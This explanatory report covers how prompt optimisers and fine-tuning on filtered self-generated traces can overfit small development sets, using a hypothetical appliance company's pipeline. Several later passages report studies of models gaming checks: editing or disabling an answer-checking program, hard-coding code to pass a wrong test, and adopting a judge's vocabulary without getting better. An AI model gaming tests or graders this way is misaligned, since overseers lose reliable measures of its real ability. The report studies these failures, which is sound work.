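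These figures come from a fairly light search. The settings were random, so no result influenced the next attempt, and most runs stopped at 30 models. The gap was still small in a follow-up with 100 models per run and larger data sets. Fregonara and colleagues note that searches which learn from earlier results could overfit more, and that their figures cover a single search, whereas many groups may tune on the same benchmark over the years.

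### How a chained pipeline compares

Size is the most obvious difference. For one prompt fixed in advance, the 95% margin from the previous section is 0.6 points with 50,000 examples, 1.9 points with 5,000, and 9.6 points with the company's 200. If the gains on RTE are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, tuning on 200 would gain roughly 2 to 4.5 points. That is a rough extrapolation from a different kind of task, but it is close to the estimates for choosing among similar prompts.

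Short descriptions also offer less reassurance at this size. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the general bound for a 32-token description is about 6 points on 50,000 examples, 20 points on 5,000 and 98 points on 200. The bound is very loose because it counts every possible string of tokens, including nonsense. Still, a guarantee that is useful for a large benchmark provides almost no assurance for the company's development set, and many optimised prompts are much longer than 32 tokens.

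A prompt search may also get more detailed feedback, including individual questions and their answers. Kaggle's entrants saw only one total per submission, and the explorers in the main experiments of Bertran and colleagues saw a score or a single bit. A developer who sees only totals is unlikely to combine them as the coin-toss attack did, but a program that reads failed questions and rewrites the prompt to fix them can fit individual questions in normal use.

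Access to the examples does no harm by itself. ImageNet's validation images and labels are open to researchers, and Recht and colleagues still found no sign that reuse had slowed real progress. The danger comes from how the tuning process uses the examples. The company's chain fine-tunes the model on development questions and then uses the same questions to choose a checkpoint. The agents in the stress test did much the same when they trained on their development examples and reported the score. The agents were told to win by any means, while the company would only be trying to save on labelling, but in both cases the model would have been trained on the evaluation questions.

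A company that kept development questions out of the training file, gave the prompt search only total scores and compared a few similar prompts would be much closer to the harmless cases. Its main remaining problem would be the small number of questions, and it could reasonably expect selection to introduce an error of a few points.

Whether a few points matter depends on the comparison. In the study by Fregonara and colleagues, tuning on test data left the ranking of model types unchanged on three benchmarks and swapped one nearly tied pair on each of the other two. They conclude that researchers should feel free to report such tuning openly. But the rankings held because every model had the same advantage, and they warn that comparing a test-tuned model with a validation-tuned one favours the test-tuned model. The company's most important comparison has a similar bias, because it measures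 how much the finished system improves on the plain starting prompt, and only the finished system has been tuned on the 200 questions.

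## What prompt search takes from the development set

How much a prompt search overfits a small development set depends on which questions it uses, which scores guide it and how many candidates it tests.

### GEPA step by step

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) divides the examples into two sets. A language model reads text from the feedback set, while the other set, called the Pareto set, is used only for scoring. The appliance company could use its 600 training questions for feedback and its 200 development questions for scoring.

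1. GEPA runs the starting prompt on all 200 development questions. It stores the 200 separate results as well as their average.

2. It chooses a prompt to revise. For each development question, it finds the best score that any prompt has reached so far and lists the prompts that reached it. It drops prompts that another prompt makes redundant. The rest form the Pareto frontier, and GEPA picks one of them at random, favouring prompts that appear on more of the lists.

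3. It runs the chosen prompt on a few training questions and records the traces. A feedback function scores each answer and adds any available explanation, such as an error message.

4. A second language model reads the current prompt, the traces and the explanations. It works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt.

5. The new prompt answers the same few training questions. If it doesn't beat its parent on them, GEPA discards it.

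6. A new prompt that passes this check answers all 200 development questions, and GEPA adds the results to its records.

7. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the development questions.

As long as the two sets have no questions in common, the rewriting model never sees a development question, so the content of the development set can't leak. If the company supplied the same 200 questions for both purposes, the model would read the questions later used to pick the winner.

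In either case, development scores still affect the result through choice, because they decide which prompts GEPA revises in step 2 and which one it returns in step 7. Step 2 also uses scores on individual questions, not just the overall average. Suppose one rewrite scores only 66% overall but is the only prompt to get the descaling question right. It stays on the frontier and may become the parent of later prompts. This can preserve a good idea that an average would hide, but it can equally preserve a lucky answer.

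The check in step 5 saves money by removing bad rewrites early, but passing it is weak evidence of improvement. Giummarra and colleagues used five questions for it. If a rewrite is as good as its parent and the two disagree on 20% of questions, the rewrite will score higher than the parent on five questions about 28% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because the model wrote the new prompt after reading those five questions.

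Chu, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured how often such local improvements carry over in *AgentGrad*, a method for tuning systems in which several model-driven agents work together. On two tasks, 72% of its rewrites did better on the training failures that led to them, but only 27% of those successful rewrites also raised the validation score.

### How MIPROv2 and SkillOpt differ

MIPROv2 searches over instructions and demos together. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and chooses the next combination to try based on that model. Demos are complete worked examples, so this method puts example text into the prompt by design.

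SkillOpt edits a file of advice, called a skill, that a model reads before each task. A second model proposes a few additions, deletions or replacements based on the first model's successes and failures on a batch of training questions. SkillOpt keeps the edited file only if it beats the best score so far on a separate selection set. It also records rejected edits to make the second model less likely to propose them again, so even a rejection passes some information from the selection set to later rounds.

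| Program | Example text that enters the search | What development scores decide |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | A few training questions per round, with traces and comments | Which prompts to revise, and which one to return |
| MIPROv2 | Worked examples, which become demos | Which combinations to try next, and which one to return |
| SkillOpt | Batches of training questions, with successes and failures | Whether each edit stays, and which edits to avoid later |

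### Why DSPy reverses the usual split

For most prompt optimisers, DSPy's guidance recommends 20% of the data for training and 80% for validation. Machine-learning developers usually do the opposite, because adjusting millions or billions of weights requires most of the examples. A prompt search only needs enough training examples to suggest ideas or supply a few demos. It needs many scored questions for the harder task of telling similar candidates apart. DSPy's guidance also warns that prompt optimisers often overfit small training sets, which a large validation set helps to reveal.

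If the company pooled its 800 non-test questions and followed this advice, it would have 160 for training and 640 for validation. The gain expected by chance from picking the best of 20 equally good rewrites would fall from 5.9 points to 3.3.

That works well for a prompt search on its own. In a chain, however, fine-tuning comes next, and 160 training questions would yield only about 112 usable traces at the system's starting accuracy, compared with 420 under the original split. The company would also have 640 labelled questions in its validation set and would be strongly tempted to fine-tune on them. DSPy recommends the more usual arrangement for GEPA, with as many training examples as possible and a validation set just large enough to represent the task.

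### Comparing measured gains with luck

In October 2026, Giummarra and colleagues tested GEPA and SkillOpt on two tasks, keeping a test set out of both searches. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, and MATH-500 is a set of competition mathematics problems. Each task had 150 training and 100 validation questions, though SkillOpt used only 50 of the validation questions on MATH-500. The test sets had 500 questions for HotpotQA and 250 for MATH-500. Every search started from a one-line instruction, and Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the changes.

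The table shows the four runs in which the prompted model was DeepSeek V4 Flash. The luck column comes from the sign-flipping simulation described earlier.

| Run | Scored questions | Candidates | Gain on those questions | Gain from luck alone: median (95th percentile) | Change on test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | +1.3 | 2.6 (4.6) | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | +0.8 | 5.9 (9.1) | −6.2 |
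| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | +6.0 | 6.2 (9.8) | +0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | +6.0 | 1.9 (4.9) | +4.4 |

All figures are in points, and each row uses a single metric. The GEPA rows use a combined score that also includes correct formatting and completed calls. SkillOpt's HotpotQA row uses F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, and its MATH-500 row counts exact matches.

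Three of the four gains were smaller than luck alone would typically produce, and none of those three carried over to the test set. One of them was SkillOpt's six-point gain on MATH-500, which amounted to three extra correct answers out of 50. GEPA also gained six points on MATH-500, but this was much stronger evidence of a real improvement because GEPA had scored only three candidates, on twice as many questions. Its gain was the only one above the 95th percentile of what luck would produce, and about three-quarters of it carried over to the test set.

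On HotpotQA, SkillOpt accepted one of 20 proposed edits, an instruction to include qualifying phrases in answers, such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211". The edit helped on the selection questions because a few of their reference answers included such a phrase. On the test questions, it made the model's answers longer and lowered its score.

A harmful edit can pass in this way because rewrites usually differ in quality. In the simulation, the luckiest of 20 edits typically looks 5.9 points better than it is. If all 20 edits made the system about six points worse, the luckiest would still roughly match the old score. SkillOpt accepts any improvement, however small, so a search with many poor candidates can choose an edit that does real damage.

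### What the successful run learned

GEPA increased exact-match accuracy on 250 test problems from MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8%, which raises the separate question of what the prompt improved. Giummarra and colleagues examined every problem whose result changed and found that 18 had gone from wrong to right and four from right to wrong.

In 12 of the 18 improvements, the model had previously used up its output limit without giving a final answer. GEPA's prompt told it to output only the answer in the required form, and it finished. In the other six, the original answer was mathematically equivalent to the reference but in the wrong format, such as 106 without a degree sign. No case was found in which GEPA's prompt had corrected faulty mathematics.

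Finishing an answer helps a user, but adding a degree sign might not. The test set used the same grader as the search, so its scores could not distinguish between the two. The gain therefore held on new problems scored by that grader, but it is weak evidence of better mathematical ability.

Giummarra and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model, Qwen3.8-27B. GEPA again improved performance on MATH-500, raising the test-set exact-match score by 7.6 points. On HotpotQA, it found no better prompt than the starting one, which it returned unchanged.

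SkillOpt's HotpotQA run with Qwen gained 15.6 points on the selection questions and lost 3.2 on the test questions. This looks like the most dramatic failure in the study largely because the two changes were measured from different baselines. The selection baseline was the starting skill, which scored 62.0%, and the test baseline was the plain prompt with no skill, which scored 82.2%. The final skill scored 77.6% on the selection set and 78.9% on the test set, so its selection score was not inflated.

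The selection questions were probably not much harder than the test set, since DeepSeek with the plain prompt had a combined score of 83.0% on the same 100 questions and 84.6% on the test set. More likely, the starting skill or the way SkillOpt ran the model lowered Qwen's score, and the accepted edit mostly repaired that loss, so overfitting to the selection questions is not the best explanation for the reversal. A developer can avoid this confusion by scoring the plain prompt and the tuned system on the same questions with the same method.

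### Very small development sets

The optimism gap is the gain on the reused validation questions minus the gain on untouched test questions. Mitra and Mahmud measured it across 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, most with 14 to 32 validation questions. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on test, a gap of 2.7 points. Validation accuracy improved in 12 runs. Test accuracy also improved in nine of those, and in the other three the edited prompt got one fewer test question right.

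Some gaps are much larger than the average. In one run, GPT-4.1 Mini judged whether statements were hearsay under US law. Validation accuracy rose from 76% to 96% on 25 questions, but on 49 test questions the new prompt got only one more right than the old one, fixing seven answers and breaking six. When two prompts disagree that often, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy on 25 questions is about 10 points, so a 20-point gain is only two standard errors.

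Choosing the prompt with the best validation score may not be the main cause of the average gap between validation and test gains. Eight of the 17 runs returned the last prompt they produced, whatever its validation score. They gained an average of 7.8 points on validation and 3.4 on test. The other nine runs selected by validation score and gained an average of 8.0 and 6.7. The two groups used mostly different models, so the comparison is imperfect. But in both groups the rewriting model read validation questions from the second round on, so its prompts could fit those questions even without selection by score.

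A small development set can also fail to separate a useful prompt from a harmful one. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) optimised prompts for a panel of three language-model agents that judged whether evidence supported a claim. On 24 development examples, two optimised versions each got 16 right, one more than the original. On 120 held-out examples, one version appeared to help, scoring 59.2% against the original's 53.3%, while the other appeared to hurt, scoring 50.8%.

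With 24 examples and 20% disagreement between two prompts, the standard error of a comparison is about nine points, larger than the 8.3-point difference Ji found. The held-out figures are uncertain too. Repeated runs of the original prompt on the 120 examples varied by about 3.3 points, and the better prompt's gain was not statistically significant after a correction for the seven alternatives tested. However, that prompt again beat the original by five points on a second set of 120 examples.

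Prompt search can select a harmful edit even when the development set is somewhat larger. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes a search that kept any change that raised the score on 40 programming problems. One change told the model to stop once it thought its program would pass the first example in the problem statement. Scores rose on four problems, fell on two and stayed the same on 34, which raised the average by four points. On 300 test problems, the same change lowered the average from 75.1% to 67.0%.

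### Tuning and scoring on the same 20 questions

Gao and colleagues also ran a stress test on HotpotQA, in which the search used the same 20 questions to propose changes and to decide whether to keep them. In each round, it could change which passages the model saw or edit a memory of earlier cases, and it kept any change that raised the score on those questions. The researchers scored each version on 100 test questions and averaged the results over five runs.

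The validation gain peaked at 24.4 points. The average test gain peaked at 5.1 points after the first round and then declined, and by round 10 the system was 2.2 points worse on the test set than at the start. The optimism gap was therefore at least 19 points when the validation gain peaked.

One question from a run shows how the score could rise so much. The system had to name the lead remix on an album of Lady Gaga remixes. It answered "Starsmith Remix", but the correct answer was "Bad Romance". The search then stored the full question, the correct answer and the location of the supporting facts in the memory. When the same question came up again, the software retrieved the stored answer.

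The entry included advice for other questions, which was to treat the case only as an analogy and check the evidence. But it most reliably helped by supplying the answer to a question the search would score again. If the appliance company let a search save failed development questions this way, it would see the same kind of improvement.

These experiments kept the written instructions fixed, so the 24-point figure can't be used to predict results for GEPA or MIPROv2. The search could easily store answers in the memory, and the company's prompt search could do something similar by adding development questions as demos or writing their answers into the instructions.

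### Example content inside finished prompts

Prompt searches copy details from the examples they use into the prompts they produce. A prompt that Agrawal and colleagues publish for HotpotQA includes the search "Madeira archipelago population in 2011" to illustrate the general rule of looking for figures on the wider region when the first result covers only a small parish.

AgentGrad's prompt for HotpotQA also mentions Madeira's population in 2011, a parish on the island and the American politician Dan Boren. Chu and colleagues used GEPA's data splits, so both programs probably processed the same training question. Its details ended up in both final prompts, although the methods and models differed.

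AgentGrad also uses correct answers more directly in revising prompts than GEPA's basic procedure does. When the system fails on a training question, AgentGrad gives one agent at a time a hint based on the correct answer or on requirements the answer must meet. If the final answer then becomes correct, AgentGrad treats that agent's new output as an example of good behaviour. Another language model compares the agent's old and new outputs and suggests how to change the prompt. The correct answer can therefore influence the prompt without being copied into it.

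Chu and colleagues try to keep details of specific examples out of the prompt. They tell the hinted agent not to quote or mention the reference answer, and they tell the rewriting model to avoid rules that solve only those examples. Dan Boren's name still ended up in the prompt, so these instructions don't work reliably.

SkillOpt's advice for MATH-500 is a similar mixture. Some entries describe general strategies, such as simplifying the inner part of a nested problem first. Giummarra and colleagues found that other entries, including a special case about a triangle with sides 8, 15 and 17, came from particular training problems.

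Mitra and Mahmud looked for copying more systematically. They instructed the rewriting model not to reuse the situation from any example, even with different names. They then searched 19 prompts for eight-word sequences that also occurred in the data. Sixteen prompts contained none, and the other three shared only a standard mathematical phrase or a pattern of true-or-false options. The search would not have found paraphrases or shorter details such as a person's name.

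The source of the copied detail matters most. Text from a training question may waste space or distract the model, but it does not directly inflate the score on separate development questions. It becomes a problem if the company later uses that training question for evaluation, for example to choose a checkpoint. Text from a development question inflates the development score immediately, and it is still in the prompt when the next stage begins.

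### Are prompts too short to overfit?

Theory gives a reason to expect little overfitting from prompts. *Understanding Prompt Engineering May Not Require Rethinking Generalization* (Akinwande et al., 2024) studied image classifiers controlled by text prompts, using a language model to measure how predictable each prompt was. A predictable prompt takes few bits to describe, which keeps the description-length bound on test error small. For ImageNet, the bound was often within a few percentage points of the actual test error.

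As with the 32-token descriptions, the guarantee is much weaker for the company's 200 questions. If a language model can describe a prompt in 60 bits, the bound allows an error of about two points with 50,000 examples and about 34 points with 200 examples.

Optimised prompts are also often much longer. In the Qwen experiment, GEPA's prompt increased the average input for a MATH-500 problem from about 163 tokens to 1,414. Even at one bit per extra token, the bound for 200 questions would be wider than the whole scale. The prompt's length therefore offers no useful guarantee against overfitting, but this doesn't show that the prompt overfitted, and it did well on the test set.

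Overfitting by a few points takes very little information. The company's expected gain of 5.9 points from luck comes from choosing among 20 equally good prompts. That choice carries less than five bits, and the winning prompt could be a single short sentence.

A prompt can fit the evaluation questions much more closely when the search can read them. Mitra and Mahmud tested this with 64 hearsay questions. When they kept the questions out of the search, optimisation raised accuracy from 68.8% to 73.4%, a gain of three correct answers. When they gave the search the same questions as feedback, accuracy reached 95.3%, a gain of 17 correct answers over the starting prompt. This was one small diagnostic run without a further test set, so some of the extra gain may have been real learning, but the prompt's length did not prevent a large rise in the score.

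The theory is more convincing for a short instruction chosen on thousands of examples, and it fits the finding by Bertran and colleagues that 32 tokens were usually enough to rebuild a good result. A short instruction also can't hold the answers to 200 unrelated questions, so the largest gaps are unlikely unless the search can add demos or a memory. For the company, though, the size of the development set and whether the search can read it indicate the risk better than prompt length does.

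## How filtered traces carry the development set into the weights

Fine-tuning after a prompt search trains the model on answers it wrote under the winning prompt. Habits the prompt encouraged and answers that passed the grader by luck can then end up in the weights. If those answers came from development questions, the development score will rise even though nobody copied the reference answers into the training data.

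### Training a model on its own successes

Fine-tuning a model on its own filtered traces is a form of self-training. For any one question, the filter changes the mix of traces in a simple way:

share of trace t in the kept data = p(t) / P(pass) if t passes, and 0 if it fails

Here p(t) is the chance that the prompted model writes trace t, and P(pass) is the chance that a trace for this question passes. If half the traces pass, each passing trace becomes twice as common. Fine-tuning then makes the model more likely to write whatever the passing traces have in common, which includes sound reasoning but also any phrasing or shortcut that came from the prompt.

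The filter also changes which questions the model learns from, because traces for easy questions pass more often. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on 1,000 traces with training on only the 421 that reached the right answer. Filtering removed most of the long, exploratory attempts at difficult problems, and the standard deviation of trace length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300. The model trained on all 1,000 did substantially better, but it also had more than twice as many examples, so the result doesn't show that wrong answers are useful in themselves.

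### BetterTogether's three steps

Soylu and colleagues designed BetterTogether to let a model teach itself in this way. For HotpotQA, their program calls the model three times per question, with a separate prompt for each call. The first call writes a search query, the second writes another after reading the retrieved passages, and the third writes the answer. BetterTogether's full sequence is prompt search, fine-tuning, then a second prompt search.

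The prompt search runs the program on some training questions and keeps the traces with correct final answers. It tries six versions of the program, with up to three demos per prompt taken from those traces, and returns the version that scores best on a separate set of questions.

Fine-tuning uses a procedure called BootstrapFinetune:

1. Run the program, with its optimised prompts, on all the training questions.
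2. Keep the traces whose final answer is correct.
3. Split each trace into pairs, each consisting of one prompt and the model's response to it. A HotpotQA trace gives three pairs.
4. Replace the optimised prompt in each pair with a plain one.
5. Combine the pairs from all three calls into one data set.
6. Fine-tune the model on it.
7. Put the tuned model back into the program.

Because of step 4, the model is trained to give its best-prompted responses without the instructions or demos that produced them. This moves behaviour from the prompt into the weights. Step 4 also makes the training file harder to audit, because a search for the optimised prompt's wording would find nothing even though that prompt influenced every response in the file.

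Searching for a prompt before fine-tuning also supplies more training data. Mistral 7B answered 17.2% of HotpotQA test questions correctly with the plain prompt and 33.8% after one prompt search. If its accuracy on the training questions was similar, the search raised the number of usable traces from about 170 to about 340 per 1,000 questions. On Iris, a small flower-classification task, Llama 2 7B answered no questions correctly with the plain prompt, so fine-tuning could not come first.

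The current version of DSPy's BootstrapFinetune still runs on the whole training set and leaves the demos in the program's prompts after fine-tuning unless the developer chooses otherwise.

### Which questions each step could use

For HotpotQA, Soylu and colleagues took 1,000 training questions and 500 development questions from the benchmark's original training set. Their 1,500 test questions came from its original validation set.

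| Step | Questions available | Use |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt search | 100 of the 1,000 training questions | Supply demos |
| First prompt search | Another 250 of the 1,000 | Score candidate prompts |
| Fine-tuning | All 1,000 | Supply traces |
| Second prompt search | 100 of the same 1,000, after reshuffling | Supply demos |
| Second prompt search | Another 250 of the 1,000 | Score candidate prompts |
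| Final report | 1,500 test questions | Score the finished program |

The 100 and the 250 questions don't overlap within each prompt search, but they do across steps. All 250 questions used to score prompts in the last step had been eligible for fine-tuning in the middle step. At 33.8% accuracy, about 85 of them would have supplied traces to Mistral's training file. About 62 of the 250 would also have been used to score prompts in the first search, assuming each shuffle was random.

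The paper does not describe any use of the 500 development questions. Scoring the prompts on them in the last step would have avoided any overlap with the fine-tuning data.

The reported results avoid this problem because they all come from the separate test set. If the tuned model remembered some answers, the scores in the second search would have been inflated, and the search might have picked a worse prompt, which would have lowered the test result rather than inflating it. The model may not have memorised much, because the fine-tuning was fairly light, with five passes over the data using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Soylu and colleagues didn't measure how much it memorised.

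### What the chain gained

These are the HotpotQA test accuracies, in percent, averaged over three runs:

| Strategy | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 17.2 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Prompt search | 33.8 | 33.3 | 46.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 22.9 | 12.2 | 34.8 |
| Two prompt searches | 33.8 | 32.6 | 46.5 |
| Prompt search, then fine-tuning | 36.3 | 32.7 | 42.8 |
| Prompt search, fine-tuning, prompt search | 37.6 | 34.8 | 46.7 |

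Prompt search produced most of the improvement. The full chain beat two prompt searches by 3.8 points for Mistral and 2.2 for Llama 2, but by 0.2 for Llama 3, where a single prompt search did slightly better. Scores varied a good deal between runs, with Mistral's three runs of the full chain ranging from 34.9% to 40.7%. A strategy that optimised both prompts and weights came first in seven of the nine task and model combinations.

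The second prompt search raised test accuracy for all three models on HotpotQA. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with training data arranged the same way, it lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.0 points. There is no clear sign that reusing the questions did serious harm in these experiments, but they did not isolate the effect of reuse.

Later models benefited less from the chain. In *ClusterFewshot*, Bar Haim, Katz and Wolf (2026) repeated the strategies with the same numbers of training, prompt-search and test questions. With the original type of prompt search, Qwen2.5 7B scored 46.0% on HotpotQA after prompt search alone and 45.1% after the full chain. Llama 3.2 3B scored 36.3% after the full chain and 40.7% after two prompt searches.

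### How luck becomes a permanent gain

The appliance company's plan is riskier because the company would train on traces from its 200 development questions and then test the tuned model on the same questions. This can raise the score even without copying from the answer key.

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Suppose the company's system always answers 100 of the 200 development questions correctly, answers each of another 80 correctly half the time, and never answers the other 20 correctly. Its expected score is 140, or 70%.

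The company runs the system once on each question. About 40 of the 80 uncertain questions pass, so the training file receives 140 traces. Suppose fine-tuning makes the model repeat those 140 answers reliably and changes nothing else. When it is next run on the development set, it gets those 140 right plus about half of the 40 uncertain questions that failed. Its score rises to 160 out of 200, or 80%, while its accuracy on new questions is still 70%.

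The reference answers reached the model through the grader, which passes a trace only if its final answer matches the reference. The filtered traces therefore contain the reference answers, even though the model generated the traces itself.

More attempts make this worse. If the company runs the system ten times on each question and keeps any trace that passes, it will collect a correct answer for nearly all of the 80 uncertain questions. The training file then covers about 180 development questions, and a model that remembers them all scores about 90%. Later comparisons between prompts would also lose their value, because only the 20 questions that the system never gets right could still distinguish one prompt from another.

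In real fine-tuning, a model won't remember every trace, and some of what it learns from them will also help with new questions. Both memory and learning raise the development score, so the score can't be used to tell them apart. Fregonara and colleagues got near-perfect scores by training on test examples, which shows that the risk of memorisation inflating the score is larger when training is heavy.

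The grader can also add randomness. If it is a language model, it may pass an answer on one run and fail the same answer on the next. The filter chooses both the demos and the fine-tuning data, and DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family* warns that demos chosen this way depend on noise in the metric as much as on the quality of the program.

Keeping the development questions out of the training file prevents the model from memorising them. They still influence the prompt that produced the traces, but this effect is usually much smaller than that of memorisation. For example, the expected gain from choosing among 20 equally good prompts is 5.9 points.

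### How a filter multiplies a trick

A trick here means any way of passing the metric without doing the work the metric is supposed to measure. If a trick passes more often than honest work does, each round of filtering and training makes it more common.

Let r be the share of traces that use the trick, and suppose the trick always passes. Honest traces pass with probability h. The trick's share of the kept data is then:

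r / (r + (1 − r)·h)

Suppose 10% of traces use the trick and honest traces pass half the time. Out of 100 traces, the filter keeps all 10 that use the trick and 45 of the 90 honest ones, so the trick appears in 10 of the 55 kept traces, or 18%. If each tuned model uses the trick as often as it appeared in the traces it was trained on, the trick's share of kept traces rises to 31% in the second round and 47% in the third.

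The pattern is clearer in the odds, meaning the number of tricks per honest trace. Each round divides the odds by h, which here doubles them. They start at 1 to 9 and become 2 to 9, 4 to 9 and 8 to 9.

The calculation assumes that the tuned model copies the proportions in its training data exactly, that the trick works equally well on every question, and that honest work never gets better. Training on correct answers should improve honest work, which slows the growth:

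| Round of filtering | Trick's share if honest traces always pass 50% of the time | Trick's share if their pass rate goes from 50% to 70% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 10% | 10% |
| First | 18% | 18% |
| Second | 31% | 24% |
| Third | 47% | 28% |

The trick's share still grows in the second case, but more slowly. It would shrink only if the trick passed less often than honest work.

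A trick doesn't have to pass every time. For the appliance company, answers that use the manuals' abbreviations might pass 90% of the time and other answers 68%. If 10% of answers use the abbreviations, the overall score is about 70%, the company's starting point. One round of filtering raises the share of answers that use them only from 10% to 13%.

Prompt search can make a much larger difference. Suppose the winning prompt encourages the abbreviations, and the share of answers that use them rises to 40%. The score rises to about 77%, although customers get no better answers. Filtering then raises the share to 47%, and fine-tuning teaches the model to write the abbreviations even with a plain prompt.

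### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

A filter that checks only the final answer also keeps traces whose reasoning is wrong. Soylu and colleagues give an example in which Mistral was asked for the smallest North American deer subject to Foster's rule, which concerns changes in body size among animals on islands. Mistral first described the rule as a formula for estimating weight from the surface area of the ears, and later as a reference to endangered deer in the Florida Keys, but still gave the right answer, the Key deer. If a training question produced a trace like this, BootstrapFinetune would keep it and train the model on the invented explanations.

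*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) gives an example from school mathematics. Jo is on page 90 of a 210-page book and was on page 60 an hour ago. The problem is to work out how long the rest will take. The model finds that 120 pages remain. It then calculates that Jo read "−30 pages an hour ago", drops the minus sign and gets the correct answer of four hours.

Estimates of how often correct solutions contain invalid steps depend heavily on what counts as a fault. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model check correct solutions from three other models, and it found invalid steps in 20–40% of them. They also found that many models are too strict as judges and mark down something as minor as an unsimplified fraction, so such figures may be too high.

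Other work separates serious faults from minor ones. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a panel of models to check one model's solutions to problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. Solutions with correct answers averaged 0.99 defects, of which only 0.17 were fatal, so at most about 17% of these solutions contained a fatal defect. Solutions with wrong answers averaged 2.31 fatal defects. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 traces that contained a reasoning error but reached the correct answer. The error seriously undermined the argument for that answer in only two of them. Many of the other errors were in side remarks, or in explorations that the model later abandoned or corrected.

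Most faulty steps in correct solutions therefore seem fairly harmless, but training doesn't necessarily remove the harmful ones. Ding and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so makes similar ones more likely. The model's accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct solutions with faulty reasoning stayed near 30%, as one would expect when the reward treats sound and faulty solutions alike. When they penalised faulty solutions, accuracy on another competition set improved, though more slowly at first. They concluded that shortcuts help a weak model progress early but hold it back later.

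A faulty trace on a development question is especially misleading for the appliance company. A model that has memorised the trace will answer that question correctly again, but the same reasoning may fail on a customer's question.

### Behaviour that outlasts its prompt

Training a prompt's benefits into the weights can be very useful. *P²O* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses GEPA to find prompts for training problems that a model solves in at most one of six attempts. The model writes solutions with those prompts, and reinforcement learning then makes the successful solutions more likely when the model sees only the original problem.

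A four-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 63.0% on six separate mathematics benchmarks, compared with 54.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning. It no longer needed the special prompts. Lu and colleagues also had to skip words whose probability depended too strongly on the prompt. One training run without this precaution collapsed near the end.

Unwanted behaviour can transfer in the same way, even when a filter removes every visible instance of it. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the supplied tests was wrong. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that meant writing special code for the wrong one, and the model did so in 28% of its answers. The experimenters sampled ten answers per problem, kept only honest solutions, checked them by hand, and then trained the model on them without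 the system prompt.

The trained model cheated significantly more often than the original on new problems from the same source. When the experimenters kept the system prompt in the training examples, cheating fell instead. Half of the reasoning traces that preceded the honest solutions mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. Training on these traces without the system prompt likely taught the model to think about the tests when nobody had asked it to.

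BootstrapFinetune makes the same kind of switch when it replaces the optimised prompt with a plain one. A prompt search that optimises accuracy would not normally produce an instruction to cheat, so the effect should usually be weaker. But the experimenters could recognise cheating and remove it. The company's filter removes only what its grader marks wrong, so it would keep any trick the grader marks correct. The experiment also covered only one kind of programming task, and its effect varied between models. Two newer models, which already cheated often, cheated less after this training, though still more than after training with the system prompt left in.

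*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tracked how a way of cheating passed through a filter and into later training. The task was to combine given numbers in a calculation that reached a target. The model also received the program that checked its answer, and it could cheat by editing that program.

1. OpenAI's o4-mini produced about 16,000 traces. It sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution.
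2. The researchers kept the 15,599 traces that passed the check. About 1.2% of these were cheats. Nearly everything passed, so the filter hardly increased the share of cheats, but it did not remove them.
3. They fine-tuned several smaller models on the kept traces. Afterwards the models almost never cheated.
4. They then trained those models by reinforcement learning, with a pass on the same check as the main reward. Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B ended up cheating in more than 96% of their answers in the final evaluation.

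Most models that skipped the fine-tuning did not learn to cheat during reinforcement learning, so the few examples of cheating in the filtered data made a large difference. The examples also influenced how models cheated. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B almost always disabled the check, while a smaller model that had learned to cheat without the examples changed the target number. But Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated, even after training on the same traces. In a further test with 2,000 traces per model, raising the share of cheats from 5% to 10% or 20% made all three models start cheating sooner.

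A developer who tested the models straight after fine-tuning would have found almost nothing wrong, because the cheating became common only when a later stage rewarded it. A chained pipeline with several rounds of filtering or prompt search has later stages of this kind.

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) describes how a prompt makes an exploit more common, selection among the outputs amplifies it, and training on the selected outputs fixes it in the weights. Wahi supports the first step with an example from a production system, where a prompt change raised the share of explanations that an automated judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. This was mostly because the system adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and it became no more precise at finding defects.

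For the second step, Wahi gives a small mathematical example with five possible outputs. The scorer gives its highest mark to a poor output that the model writes only 0.5% of the time. If the model writes 100 outputs and the scorer picks the one it marks highest, it picks the poor one about 39% of the time. Selecting from a few outputs improves true quality, but selecting from thousands makes it worse than no selection.

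Wahi ran no new experiments with language models, so the full route remains an argument, although other studies support its separate steps. The argument implies that checking only the last stage can miss changes made earlier. The appliance company could confirm that its fine-tuning file contains no development questions and that every trace in it passed the grader, and still not discover that the prompt search had already led the system to write "min".

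## Choosing checkpoints and repeating the stages

After fine-tuning, the appliance company has to choose a checkpoint, and it may then search for a new prompt with the same 200 development questions. If a prompt or checkpoint is chosen because it scored well by chance, that choice can affect the data and comparisons at the next stage.

### How much luck a row of checkpoints adds

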